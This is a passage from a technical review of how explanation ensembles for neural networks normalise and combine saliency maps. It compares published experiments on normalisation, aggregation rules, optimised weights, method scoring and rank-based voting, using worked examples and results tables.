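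Most of these tests would take little computing time for anyone who has the component maps. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues report that normalising and averaging the maps takes about a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics card, and their EnsembleXAI library is open source. The robustness tests would take longer because they need new component maps for each altered photograph.

No replication or revision of the table appears to exist. In *CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation*, Hryniewska-Guzik, Longo and Biecek (2024) later combined maps with a convolutional network instead of a fixed rule.

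## Do other experiments agree?

Other experiments agree only partly. Mahlau and Nolde also found standardisation a good choice for averaging maps, although another normalisation did better on each of their two tests. They did not test median-IQR scaling. Only Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues appear to have tested it on ensembles, so their poor results for it are unconfirmed. Most applied studies use one normalisation without comparing it with others.

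### Five ways to average seven maps

Mahlau and Nolde averaged the same seven component maps in five ways: without normalisation, and after min-max, standardisation, L1 or L2 scaling. Min-max performed best on insertion, and the L1 and L2 norms performed best on deletion. Standardisation was a close second on both tests, so they recommend it as the best balance. They present these results as curves and in prose, but their table of scores covers only the aggregation rules, so the size of the gaps is hard to determine.

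The min-max result surprised the researchers, because min-max depends on only two pixels of each map. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) uses the L2 norm instead of dividing by the maximum for a similar reason, since the maximum is sensitive to outliers. Min-max probably performed best here, despite being crude, because it happened to give more weight to the maps that do well on the test.

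Grad-CAM and RISE did well on insertion, where their curves rose steadily. Their maps are broad, with many high scores, and min-max normalisation gives extra weight to maps like these. The maps that did best on deletion, such as those from Integrated Gradients, did much worse on insertion.

Two simplified maps show how far the weights can move. One is a RISE map with a mean of 0.31, a standard deviation of 0.02 and scores from 0.26 to 0.38. The other is an Integrated Gradients map with a mean of zero, a range of 15 standard deviations and an average absolute score of 0.7 standard deviations, which is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution. Their effective weights in an average are:

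| Normalisation | RISE map | Integrated Gradients map |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 71% | 29% |
| Standardisation | 50% | 50% |
| L2 norm | 6% | 94% |
| L1 norm | 4% | 96% |

The order in this table matches the published results. Min-max, at one end, won on insertion, and the two norms, at the other end, won on deletion, with standardisation in between. In this example, only standardisation avoids the imbalance of min-max. The two norms include RISE's offset in its size, so they shrink the map far too much. Mahlau and Nolde, however, write that L1 and L2 also avoid the imbalance, because they use the full distribution of scores, as standardisation does.

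If this explanation is right, which normalisation scores best depends on the maps in the ensemble. Min-max would do badly on insertion if the broad maps were the worst ones. The insertion test may also favour broad maps regardless of how faithful they are, because a smooth map restores whole patches that the network can recognise, while a fine-grained one restores scattered pixels.

### How much does the aggregation rule matter?

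Mahlau and Nolde also kept standardisation fixed and changed the aggregation rule. The table shows results for some of their rules on ImageNet and the German traffic signs. Several of these rules come from Bayesian optimisation.

| Rule | ImageNet insertion ↑ | ImageNet deletion ↓ | Traffic signs insertion ↑ | Traffic signs deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
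| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.3827 | 0.0301 | 0.6312 | 0.0744 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |
| Contextual improvement | 0.2646 | 0.0324 | 0.5908 | 0.0827 |

The best rule subtracts half the standard deviation across methods from a pixel's mean score. Suppose three maps all give one pixel a score of 2 and give another pixel scores of 6, 0 and 0. Both means are 2, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2.83, so the rule scores the pixels at 2 and 0.59. Bayesian optimisation usually adds the standard deviation to encourage exploring uncertain points, but this rule subtracts it to give more weight to pixels the methods agree about.

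The restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network that learns from the component maps without labels. Its settings worked on ImageNet but not on traffic signs. Probability of improvement gives nearly every pixel a score close to 0 or 1, so the map looks clean but ranks pixels poorly.

Moving from the mean to the best rule raises the ImageNet insertion score by 0.0088, or about 2%, and makes deletion very slightly worse. A bad rule has a much larger effect, as contextual improvement lowers the insertion score by 31%. The traffic-sign results are a fairer test because the settings were tuned on ImageNet, and the best rule gains 0.0058 on insertion there. Standardisation was close to the best normalisation on both tests, so the gain from picking the ideal normalisation is probably small too. Without the normalisation scores, we can't tell whether that gain is larger than the gain from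 picking the best rule.

The deletion scores barely differ between the rules. On ImageNet they range from 0.0295 to 0.0324, because replacing a few per cent of the pixels with noise ruins the prediction whichever map is used to choose them. The win for L1 and L2 on deletion may therefore matter very little.

Taking the median across methods didn't help with standardised maps. No percentile from the minimum to the maximum beat the mean on insertion, and the best was the 40th. The median could still be useful after median-IQR scaling.

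Subtracting the standard deviation also makes centring matter. Suppose one pixel scores 1 and 1 in two maps, and another scores 0 and 2. The rule gives them 1 and 0.5, so the first pixel ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from every score in the second map changes the first pixel's scores to 1 and −1, and the second pixel's to 0 and 0. The rule now gives them −0.5 and 0, so the second pixel ranks higher. Under a plain mean, the two pixels tie in both cases.

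### Adding weaker maps

When Mahlau and Nolde added maps to the ensemble one at a time, from best to worst, some of the weaker maps lowered the scores. Insertion scores fell less with the rule that subtracts half the standard deviation than with the mean, and the rule's advantage grew with the size of the ensemble. On deletion, the mean was better for small ensembles and the subtraction rule was better for large ones. They recommend combining every available map with the subtraction rule.

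Leaving a map out, as this experiment does, is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the ensemble improves when some maps are left out, then equal weights weren't the best ones, and a normalisation can score well simply by shrinking a weak map. A high score in the comparison of normalisations is therefore poor evidence that a normalisation has put the maps on the "right" scale.

### Why the two comparisons can't be pooled

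Both experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and in both the mean of standardised maps came out at or near the top for faithfulness. Almost everything else differs:

| | Mahlau and Nolde | Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component maps | 7, including Grad-CAM, PolyCAM and RISE | 12, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion |
| Normalisations | none, min-max, standardisation, L1, L2 | standardisation, second-moment scaling, median-IQR scaling |
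| Source of the statistics | each map | all of a method's maps |
| Faithfulness tests | insertion and deletion | pixel-flipping |
| Other tests | none | robustness, sparseness, random logit, pointing game |
| Images behind the scores | 2,000 | probably about 100 |

Integrated Gradients is the only method in both ensembles, although the larger one includes methods closely related to SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. Standardisation is the only normalisation in both, but it is a different operation in each because the statistics come from different sets of scores. There is no sensible way to average the scores, or to rank min-max against median-IQR scaling by comparing each with standardisation.

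The experiments also seem to conflict about aggregation rules that favour the lowest scores. With standardised maps, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues found that the minimum did much worse than the mean on pixel-flipping, which is nearly the same test as deletion. Of the percentiles Mahlau and Nolde tried, the 10th did best on deletion, and for seven maps it lies between the lowest score and the second lowest. Mahlau and Nolde's deletion scores vary so little that the conflict is probably not serious, but it shows that carrying a result from one ensemble to another is risky.

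### What applied studies do

*Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* explains a network that distinguishes two song variants of Bewick's wren. It applies min-max normalisation to a Grad-CAM map and a DeepLIFT map, then takes their mean or maximum. Its evidence is visual, apart from a count of the pixels above thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. The maximum always had the highest count, but this was guaranteed because the maximum of two maps is at least as high as each of them at every pixel.

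The maps probably don't influence the mean equally either, despite their equal weights. DeepLIFT marked only the song itself, while Grad-CAM often also marked the reverberation after it, and the paper describes DeepLIFT as easier for bird-song experts to interpret. Min-max scaling tends to give more weight to the broader map, which here is the less useful Grad-CAM map.

*Fusion-CAM* combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which masks the image with each activation channel and weights the channel by the resulting class score. For two scores $L_1$ and $L_2$ at the same pixel, it computes

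$$S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|, \qquad L_{\text{fused}} = S\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}.$$

The fused score is close to the maximum when the maps agree and close to the mean when they disagree. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The formula works only for scores between 0 and 1. Scores of 9 and 1 give a similarity of −7 and a fused score of −23. The rule therefore depends on normalisation, but the paper's step-by-step test covers denoising, weighting and fusion and does not compare other ways of scaling the maps.

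In that test, the full method reduced the average drop from 17.96% to 13.25%. Average drop measures how much confidence the model loses when the image is multiplied by the map. A map with a score of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and has a drop of zero, so the measure favours bright maps. A rule that leans towards the maximum makes maps brighter. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves this measure out because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

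Their own method merges maps from different layers of one network. It scales each map to between 0 and 1 with min-max, adds the maps using chosen weights, and applies min-max again to the result. They tried three sets of weights on separate images and kept the best, without changing the scaling. The chosen weights therefore partly compensate for what min-max does to each layer's map, and they might be wrong for a different normalisation.

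Work on tabular data has the same gap. *Beyond single-model XAI* scales explanations from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network to an L2 norm of 1 and averages them. If one model predicts the opposite class, the paper first reverses the signs in that model's explanation so that all three refer to the same class. It calls the scaling necessary but doesn't compare it with another scaling method.

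*MESD* compares the stability of explanations across groups of people. Its sensitivity tests vary the noise, the number of altered inputs and the weights of SHAP and LIME, but not the signed L1 scaling. The scaling could matter just as much, because the stability score is $1/(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the explanations before and after a small change to the input.

L1 scaling makes diffuse explanations look more stable. For example, a prediction with 12 features might have one explanation that puts its whole score on a single feature and another that spreads its score evenly over six. If the first switches to a different feature and the second switches to the remaining six, both have changed completely. After L1 scaling, the distances between the old and new explanations are 1.41 and 0.58, so the stability scores are 0.41 and 0.63. After L2 scaling, both distances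 are 1.41 and both scores are 0.41. With L1 scaling, a group could therefore appear to get steadier explanations just because its explanations involve more features.

### Vision transformers and language models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. In *ViTmiX*, Hogea, Onchis and colleagues (2024) fused four kinds of map for these models: class activation maps, gradient saliency, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and attention rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers into one map. They compared multiplying the maps with taking their geometric mean, which for two maps is the square root of the product, but they do not describe any normalisation.

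Differences in unit don't matter for these rules. If one map's scores are 100 times larger, so is every product, and the order of the pixels stays the same. But offsets matter a great deal. Scores of 1 and 2 differ by a factor of 2, but adding 10 to both reduces that factor to 1.09, and the map loses most of its influence. Min-max scaling turns the lowest score into zero, and a zero in one map cancels whatever the other map shows. Negative scores are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive score, while a negative and a positive score give a negative product, which has no real square root.

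Hogea and colleagues scored the fused maps by how well they outlined objects. On photographs of skin lesions, the geometric mean of LRP and rollout overlapped with the true outline by 62.09%, compared with 45.44% for their product. For non-negative scores, the two rules rank the pixels identically, because taking a square root doesn't change the order. The difference must therefore come from the next step, where an automatic threshold turns each map into an outline. A square root raises middling scores, from 0.25 to 0.5 for example, so the threshold can fall in a different place. Both maps would get the same deletion and insertion scores.

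Onchis (2025), in *From Explanation to Unsupervised Segmentation*, reports deletion scores, where lower is better, for the geometric mean of LRP and rollout. In the table, the fused map scored 0.18 on ImageNet images, against 0.19 for LRP alone, and 0.32 on skin lesions, against 0.45. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, both maps scored 0.12. By these figures, fusion helped with skin lesions but hardly at all on the two sets of ordinary photographs. However, another slide contradicts the table, giving a fall from 0.53 to 0.43 on Pascal VOC.

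One transformer study compares normalisations, but it uses a single kind of attribution score and tests how well it predicts human gaze, not whether it is faithful. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* tested whether scores from four CLIP models, which match images with text, predict where people look before they hear an object named. Setting negative scores to zero produced the expected effect in all four models, shifting the lowest-scoring object to zero did so in three, and a softmax did so in two. Without normalisation, the effect appeared in none. The choice of normalisation seemed to matter less for larger models.

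For language models, the features are usually tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies L1 scaling to token scores from three methods. It gives two reasons: removing a token can produce a negative score, and the size of Integrated Gradients scores depends on the scale of the model's internal representation of words. L1 scaling solves only the second problem, because dividing by a positive total leaves every sign unchanged.

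In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) combine six methods to explain a language model that classifies patients by stage of Alzheimer's disease. Their formula multiplies each method's scores by a weight and adds them up, with no scaling step. Unless the code scales the scores beforehand, the methods with the largest scores could dominate the sum. Any imbalance would carry over to the final explanations, because Mamalakis and colleagues train a second network to produce explanations that resemble the combined scores.

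## Can learned weights, ranks or votes replace normalisation?

Learned weights can't replace normalisation, because the procedures that choose them are sensitive to the scale of each map. Ranks remove every difference of scale, but they also discard the size of the scores. Voting rules work on ranks, so they have the same drawback.

### Choosing weights by testing the map

For each prediction, Decker and colleagues look for the weights whose ensemble map does best on a chosen quality measure. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the ensemble map is a convex combination of the component maps.

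This problem is easy to solve if the measure is an average squared error, as infidelity is. Each trial hides part of the image. A map's error on that trial, $r_e$, is the fall in output that its scores predict minus the fall that actually occurs. A weighted average of maps predicts the weighted average of their predictions, so its error is $\sum_e \omega_e r_e$. Squaring this and averaging over the trials gives

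$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_e \omega_e r_e\big)^2\Big] = \sum_k\sum_l \omega_k\,\omega_l\,M_{kl}, \qquad M_{kl} = \mathbb{E}[r_k r_l].$$

As a function of the weights, this is shaped like a bowl, and standard software for quadratic programs finds its lowest point.

Suppose hiding two regions lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.1. Map P predicts falls of 0.5 and 0.1, and map Q predicts 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean squared errors are 0.02 and 0.01. The best weights are 40% for P and 60% for Q, which give an error of 0.002, compared with 0.0025 for equal weights. P has the larger error but still gets a large weight because it overestimates the first fall while Q underestimates it.

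The weighted version of Rieger and Hansen's decomposition also applies here, with $r_e$ in place of a map's distance from the truth. In the example, the weighted average of the two errors is 0.014 and the spread is 0.012, so the combined map's error is 0.002. These errors come from real changes in the model's output, so there is no need to assume that a true explanation exists. This avoids the main objection to Rieger and Hansen's argument.

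The optimised map also can't do worse than the best single map on the trials used to choose the weights, because putting all the weight on one map is allowed. It could do worse on new trials. Decker and colleagues prove that the gap between the chosen weights and the best possible ones is, with high probability, below a limit that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so four times as many trials halve the limit.

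The same program can minimise average sensitivity. In that case, $r_e$ is the change in map $e$ when the image changes slightly, and the ideal change is zero.

### Why the maps still need a common scale

It might seem that an optimiser could correct for scale by itself. Dividing each map by a positive number $s_e$ doesn't change which pixel orders are reachable, because

$$\sum_e \omega_e\,\frac{\phi^e_j}{s_e} = K\sum_e v_e\,\phi^e_j, \qquad v_e = \frac{\omega_e/s_e}{K}, \quad K = \sum_k \frac{\omega_k}{s_k}.$$

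The $v_e$ are also non-negative and add up to 1. For example, equal weights on the standardised gradient map A and activation map B give the same pixel ranking as weights of 99.3% and 0.7% on the raw maps. If the objective depended only on the order of the pixels, as the deletion score does, this scaling would therefore not change the best achievable result. But deletion scores change abruptly when two pixels swap places in the ranking, so a quadratic program can't optimise them.

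Sensitivity does depend on scale. Suppose a slight change to the image alters A and B by a tenth of their size, at unrelated pixels. The program then weights each map by the inverse of its squared change. B's scores are over 200 times larger than A's, so A would get 99.998% of the weight. The optimised raw map would therefore follow A because it has the smallest numbers, whereas the raw mean followed B, which has the largest. Expressing A's gradients per unit on a 0-to-1 brightness scale would multiply them by 255 and reduce A's weight to 42%.

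Because the weights must add up to 1, the program can't set them all to zero, which would produce a blank map that never changes. But it can still reduce the sensitivity by moving weight to whichever map has the smallest numbers.

Choosing weights to minimise infidelity has a related problem. Suppose one map's predictions for every fall in the output are exactly ten times too large, and another map is blank. The best weights are 10% for the informative map and 90% for the blank one, because this shrinks the predictions to the right size. A large weight therefore doesn't always indicate a good map.

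Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide each map by its maximum before choosing the weights. The division removes the effect of units such as brightness, but it doesn't give the maps equal norms. In the earlier example, the dense map scores half of a 224 × 224 image at 1 and the sparse map scores only 500 pixels at 1, so their Euclidean norms are 158 and 22. If each map changes by a tenth of its norm, at unrelated pixels, the program gives the sparse map 98% of the weight. Dividing by the root mean square instead would give each map half the weight.

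Taking absolute values also changes which pixel orderings a weighted combination can produce, and no choice of weights can undo that. Because it removes negative scores, the resulting map gets the direction wrong whenever hiding a region raises the class score.

Normalisation is needed again when the program optimises infidelity and sensitivity together, because the two measures have different units and the larger one would dominate if they were added directly. Decker and colleagues divide each objective's matrix by its overall size before adding the matrices.

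### What the optimised weights achieved

Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 500 ImageNet photographs for each network. For each image, they used 50 trials to choose the weights and 200 new trials to score the result. The next table shows average sensitivity for VGG16 and infidelity for ResNet18. Lower is better for both, and each column combines a different set of seven methods.

| Map | Average sensitivity, VGG16 | Infidelity, ResNet18 |
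|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 | 2.916 |
| Plain mean | 0.596 | 2.928 |
| Weights chosen for robustness | 0.424 | 2.956 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.644 | 2.595 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.456 | 2.729 |

The plain mean scores worse than the best single method in both columns, while weights chosen for each column's measure score clearly better than that method. But optimising one property can harm the other. On VGG16, the weights chosen for faithfulness gave a less robust map than equal weights.

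The infidelity scores are probably less sensitive to scale than the formula suggests, because Decker and colleagues adopted the normalisation in Yeh and colleagues' code. This is presumably the factor $\beta$ that fits a map's predictions to the real changes. Decker and colleagues' published objective for choosing the weights doesn't include this factor, and adding it would mean the problem was no longer a simple quadratic program.

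The sensitivity scores are harder to trust. Guided Backpropagation scores best of the single methods, but it can produce nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". An objective that rewards stability could favour such a method for the wrong reason, and none of the published tests checks whether the optimised map changes with the class.

ROAD, a removal test, provides better evidence because it uses only how the pixels rank. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding image and measures the change in the model's confidence. With 10% of the pixels removed on ResNet18, confidence changed by −2.21 for the plain mean, −3.09 for Guided Backpropagation and −3.36 for the weights chosen for robustness. Scale alone therefore doesn't explain the robustness weights' gain over the mean, though much of that gain could come from giving Guided Backpropagation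 more weight. The weights chosen for faithfulness gave only −2.66, so a map optimised on one test of faithfulness can do worse on another than a map optimised for robustness.

The chosen weights often varied between images over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the methods given more weight also differed between networks. Some of this variation may mean little, because when two maps are nearly identical, as Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient often are, the program can move weight between them with almost no effect on the score.

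Optimised weights have an advantage when an ensemble contains weak maps, because the optimiser can give a useless map no weight. Mahlau and Nolde found that adding weak maps to a plain average could make it worse. In a smaller test of optimised weights by Decker and colleagues, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, then stayed there with six and seven.

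The time needed to choose weights depends on the objective. On ResNet18, it took 0.75 seconds per image for infidelity and 7.5 seconds for sensitivity, which requires new component maps for every altered copy of the image. On DenseNet121, a deeper network, optimising both took 38.5 seconds.

### Scoring each method first

A simpler approach is to score each method separately and use the scores as weights. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, introduced the version that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues call Autoweighted. Each method gets an Ensemble Score, $ES_e$, which is a weighted sum of quality measures, and the combined map is

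$$\phi^{\mathrm{ens}}_j = \frac{\sum_e ES_e\,\gamma_e\,\phi^e_j}{\sum_e ES_e}.$$

The $\gamma_e$ are scaling factors, so normalisation is part of the formula. Without it, the weights would have almost no effect. If two methods have Ensemble Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 57% and 43%, too close to offset the 600-fold difference in scale that can arise between a LIME map and an Integrated Gradients map. Bobek and colleagues use min-max normalisation with one minimum and maximum for all of a method's explanations, because they think scaling each explanation or feature separately would distort the relationships between scores.

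Normalisation also affects the Ensemble Score. For images, it is based on the similarity of two explanations, calculated as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their scores after both are mapped to between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has 100 superpixels and an explanation scores one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. If a slight change to the image moves the 1 to a different superpixel, the explanation has changed completely, but the similarity is still 0.98. If an explanation instead scores 50 superpixels at 1 and then switches to the other 50, the similarity is 0. The measure therefore tends to give sparse methods more weight, whether or not they are stable.

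The Ensemble Score for images combines stability under small changes to the input with consistency across different models. Consistency is a questionable measure of an explanation. If two models make the same prediction for different reasons, a faithful method should give them different maps, but this measure would penalise it. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that consistency has more to do with the models than with the explanation method. Measuring consistency also requires several trained models, which someone explaining a downloaded network may not have.

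SupervisedXAI, which Zou and colleagues devised to locate COVID-19 lesions, learns from hand-drawn outlines. It joins all the component maps for an image into one long list of numbers, then trains a kernel ridge regression to predict the outlined region, or mask. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues added an option to give images with small objects more influence on the training. They too scale the component maps first, using the second moment, for numerical stability.

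They compared both methods with the mean of standardised maps, using the same twelve component methods as in their comparison of normalisations. The times don't include computing the component maps. The SupervisedXAI row is for the version with the extra weighting.

| Ensemble | Pixel-flipping ↓ | Local Lipschitz ↓ | Sparseness ↑ | Random logit ↓ | Pointing game ↑ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
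| Mean of standardised maps | 0.023 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.790 | 0.1 |
| Autoweighted | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.344 | 0.760 | 48.7 |
| SupervisedXAI | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.735 | 0.810 | 41.9 |

Autoweighted took over 400 times as long as the mean and was no more faithful. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues point out that it behaves like a plain average when the Ensemble Scores are similar. Its map was more robust and slightly sparser than the mean's, but did worse on the random-logit test. An offset in the maps may partly explain that last result, if their version uses min-max as the original does.

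SupervisedXAI was twice as bad on pixel-flipping as the average component map, which scored 0.051. It had the highest pointing-game score, but the differences on that test could be due to chance, and the method trains on the same kind of outline that the test uses. Learning where the object is doesn't reveal what the network relied on, as in the example of the car and the road.

Its maps also had a peculiar bias, with the highest scores in the centre of the image and scores near zero at the edges. The mathematics of the regression suggests why. With a kernel matrix $K$ for the training images, a vector $k(x)$ of similarities between the new image's maps and theirs, and a penalty $\lambda$, the prediction is

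$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where each row of $Y$ is a training mask. The finished map is therefore a weighted sum of masks from other photographs. Objects are usually near the middle of a photograph, so such a sum tends to be high there. This would also explain the poor random-logit score, since the maps for two classes are mixtures of the same masks.

Training on 20 images instead of 500 cuts the time to about one second, but leaves even fewer masks to mix. The method also has to hold every map and mask in memory at once. Because the masks contain only zeros and ones, it can't properly represent evidence against a class.

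### Weighting by robustness

In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) measured how much explanation methods agree by comparing their explanations for similar inputs, and used that agreement to combine the explanations. Agreement was only an indirect guide to quality, so Pirie (2025) replaced it with robustness in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*.

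The new version of AGREE moves in steps from the input towards another example of the same class near the boundary with a different class. At each step, it measures how similar the altered input is to the original and how similar its explanation is to the original explanation. An explanation method gets a high weight if these two similarity curves match. This is better than rewarding the smallest change in the explanation, because an explanation that never changed would not reflect changes in the input.

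The weights made little difference, though. Pirie used infidelity to compare the weighted average with the plain mean, the median and the single most robust explanation. The weighted average and the plain mean did best, and performed about equally when the methods had equal robustness scores. Robustness weights also don't put attributions on a common scale, because two equally robust methods can use different units. For images, Pirie found that explanations agreed more when compared over regions such as the nose and mouth, but has not yet combined this with AGREE.

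Excluding unstable methods is a cruder form of weighting. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, left out LIME and SHAP because they are unstable, and combined the feature rankings of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Their robustness score doesn't depend on scale, because it is the average rank correlation between an input's explanation and those of similar inputs.

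They say such a score should have the property that an ensemble can't be more robust than its most robust member. This isn't true in general. Suppose two methods both score three features at (3, 2, 1). After a slight change to the input, one gives (2.4, 2.6, 1) and the other gives (3, 1.4, 1.6). Two features have swapped ranks in each, so each has a rank correlation of 0.5 with the original. Their mean is (2.7, 2.0, 1.3), which keeps the original order and so has a rank correlation of 1.

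The gain may not appear in practice. *Beyond single-model XAI*, a 2025 paper from the same group, describes the robustness of its combined explanation as an average of the robustness of its three members. In its results, however, the combined explanation scored below that average on all five datasets, for example 66.7% against 76.4% on white wine data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ensemble's test includes only altered inputs that change none of the three models' predictions.

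### Giving every map the same distribution

Replacing scores with ranks deals with scale more thoroughly than any weighting scheme. Tětková and colleagues transform every map so that its scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, keeping the pixels in the same order, and then take the mean. A common way to do this for a map of $N$ pixels is

$$\tilde{\phi}_j = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}(\phi_j) - 0.5}{N}\right),$$

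where the lowest score has rank 1 and $F^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the bell curve.

If there are no ties, every map has the same set of scores after ranking. The maps therefore have equal effective weights by any measure of scale, including the standard deviation and the interquartile range. This avoids having to choose a measure, which caused so much trouble for median-IQR scaling. Ranking also removes the constant offset in a RISE map.

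The sparse map C shows the drawback of the transformation. Tied pixels share their average rank, and the last row is the mean of A, B and C after each is transformed in this way.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, raw | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C, transformed | −0.67 | 0.32 | −0.67 | 1.53 | 0.32 | −0.67 | 0.89 | −0.67 |
| Mean of A, B and C | −0.31 | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −1.12 |

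In the raw map, pixel 4 scores 45 times as much as pixel 7. After the transformation, pixel 4 scores less than twice as much, and the result would be the same if its raw score were 0.021 instead of 0.9. As with plain ranks, pixel 7 ranks above pixel 6 in the mean because of its 0.02 in C, although pixel 6 scores higher in both A and B.

As with centring, zero loses its original meaning and now marks the middle of the ranking, so C's blank pixels become negative and the trivial scores of 0.01 become clearly positive.

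The rule for handling ties can affect the explanation. If software orders C's four blank pixels at random instead of giving them a shared rank, pixel 3 can rank anywhere from second to fifth in the mean. The problem is worse for a large map with many zeros. If half of an image's pixels tie for the lowest value, random ordering spreads them across the lower half of the bell curve, and about 18% of the variance in the transformed map is noise.

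The results for the barley fungus are also what one would expect if the mean map ordered pixels well but had poor magnitudes. Tětková and colleagues took the largest absolute value over the colour channels and compared the maps with regions marked by a person. The mean map had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, which tied for first place among 14 maps. This measure depends only on the order of the pixels. On the share of the total score inside the marked region, which depends on magnitudes, the mean map reached 0.350, and seven of the ten single methods did better, with the best at 0.551. Both measures test agreement with a person, not faithfulness to the network.

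### Voting

If only the order matters, component maps can act as voters that rank the parts of an image. Xu and colleagues divide each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, score each patch by the average absolute value of its pixels, and combine the rankings from ten methods. They test four rules:

- The Borda count gives each patch points according to its place in every ranking and adds them up, which amounts to averaging the ranks.
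- Reciprocal rank fusion adds up $1/(c + \text{rank})$, with 1 as the top rank and $c$ usually set to 60, so differences near the top count for more.
- Kemeny–Young looks for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences in the original rankings.
- The Schulze method compares patches in pairs and also takes account of indirect victories, where one patch beats a second that beats a third.

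These rules have theoretical support if the rankings are noisy copies of one correct ranking $\pi^*$. The noise model that Xu and colleagues use makes large errors exponentially rarer than small ones:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings and $\gamma$ controls how quickly large errors become rare. If the methods make independent errors, the joint probability of their rankings is proportional to $e^{-\gamma \sum_e d(\pi_e, \pi^*)}$. The most likely correct ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the methods' rankings. If $d$ counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order, this is the Kemeny–Young ranking.

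Explanation methods may not fit this model, especially if they measure different things and have no single correct ranking in common. Xu and colleagues therefore filter the maps. They combine the top few and measure how far each one is from the combined ranking. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether these distances follow the expected distribution, and keep the smallest set that passes.

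The next table shows how well ResNet-18 classified images with the 20 most important patches hidden (lower is better). The best single explanation scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on skin lesions.

| Rule | ImageNet, all maps | ImageNet, filtered | Skin lesions, all maps | Skin lesions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
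| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet, every rule does worse than the best single explanation until the filter is added, and then does better. On skin lesions, two of the rules narrowly beat it even without the filter. But the filtered ensembles do worse than the best single explanation on a second ImageNet measure, which tracks how hiding the patches affects the network's own predictions. They scored between 0.37 and 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the single explanation, where lower is again better.

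The filter may contribute more to the improvement than the voting does, because removing some of the maps can improve even a plain average. The published table includes a simple average of all ten methods but not of those the filter keeps, so it doesn't show how much each step contributes. The test for the noise model is also somewhat circular, because it must use the combined ranking in place of the correct one, which is unknown.

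Ranking regions avoids many of the ties that arise between single pixels. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, rank named parts such as a dog's eyes and ears to compare explanations across images, and note that this reduces the need for explicit normalisation. But ranking regions still requires averaging the pixel scores within each one, so a few extreme pixels can determine a region's rank.
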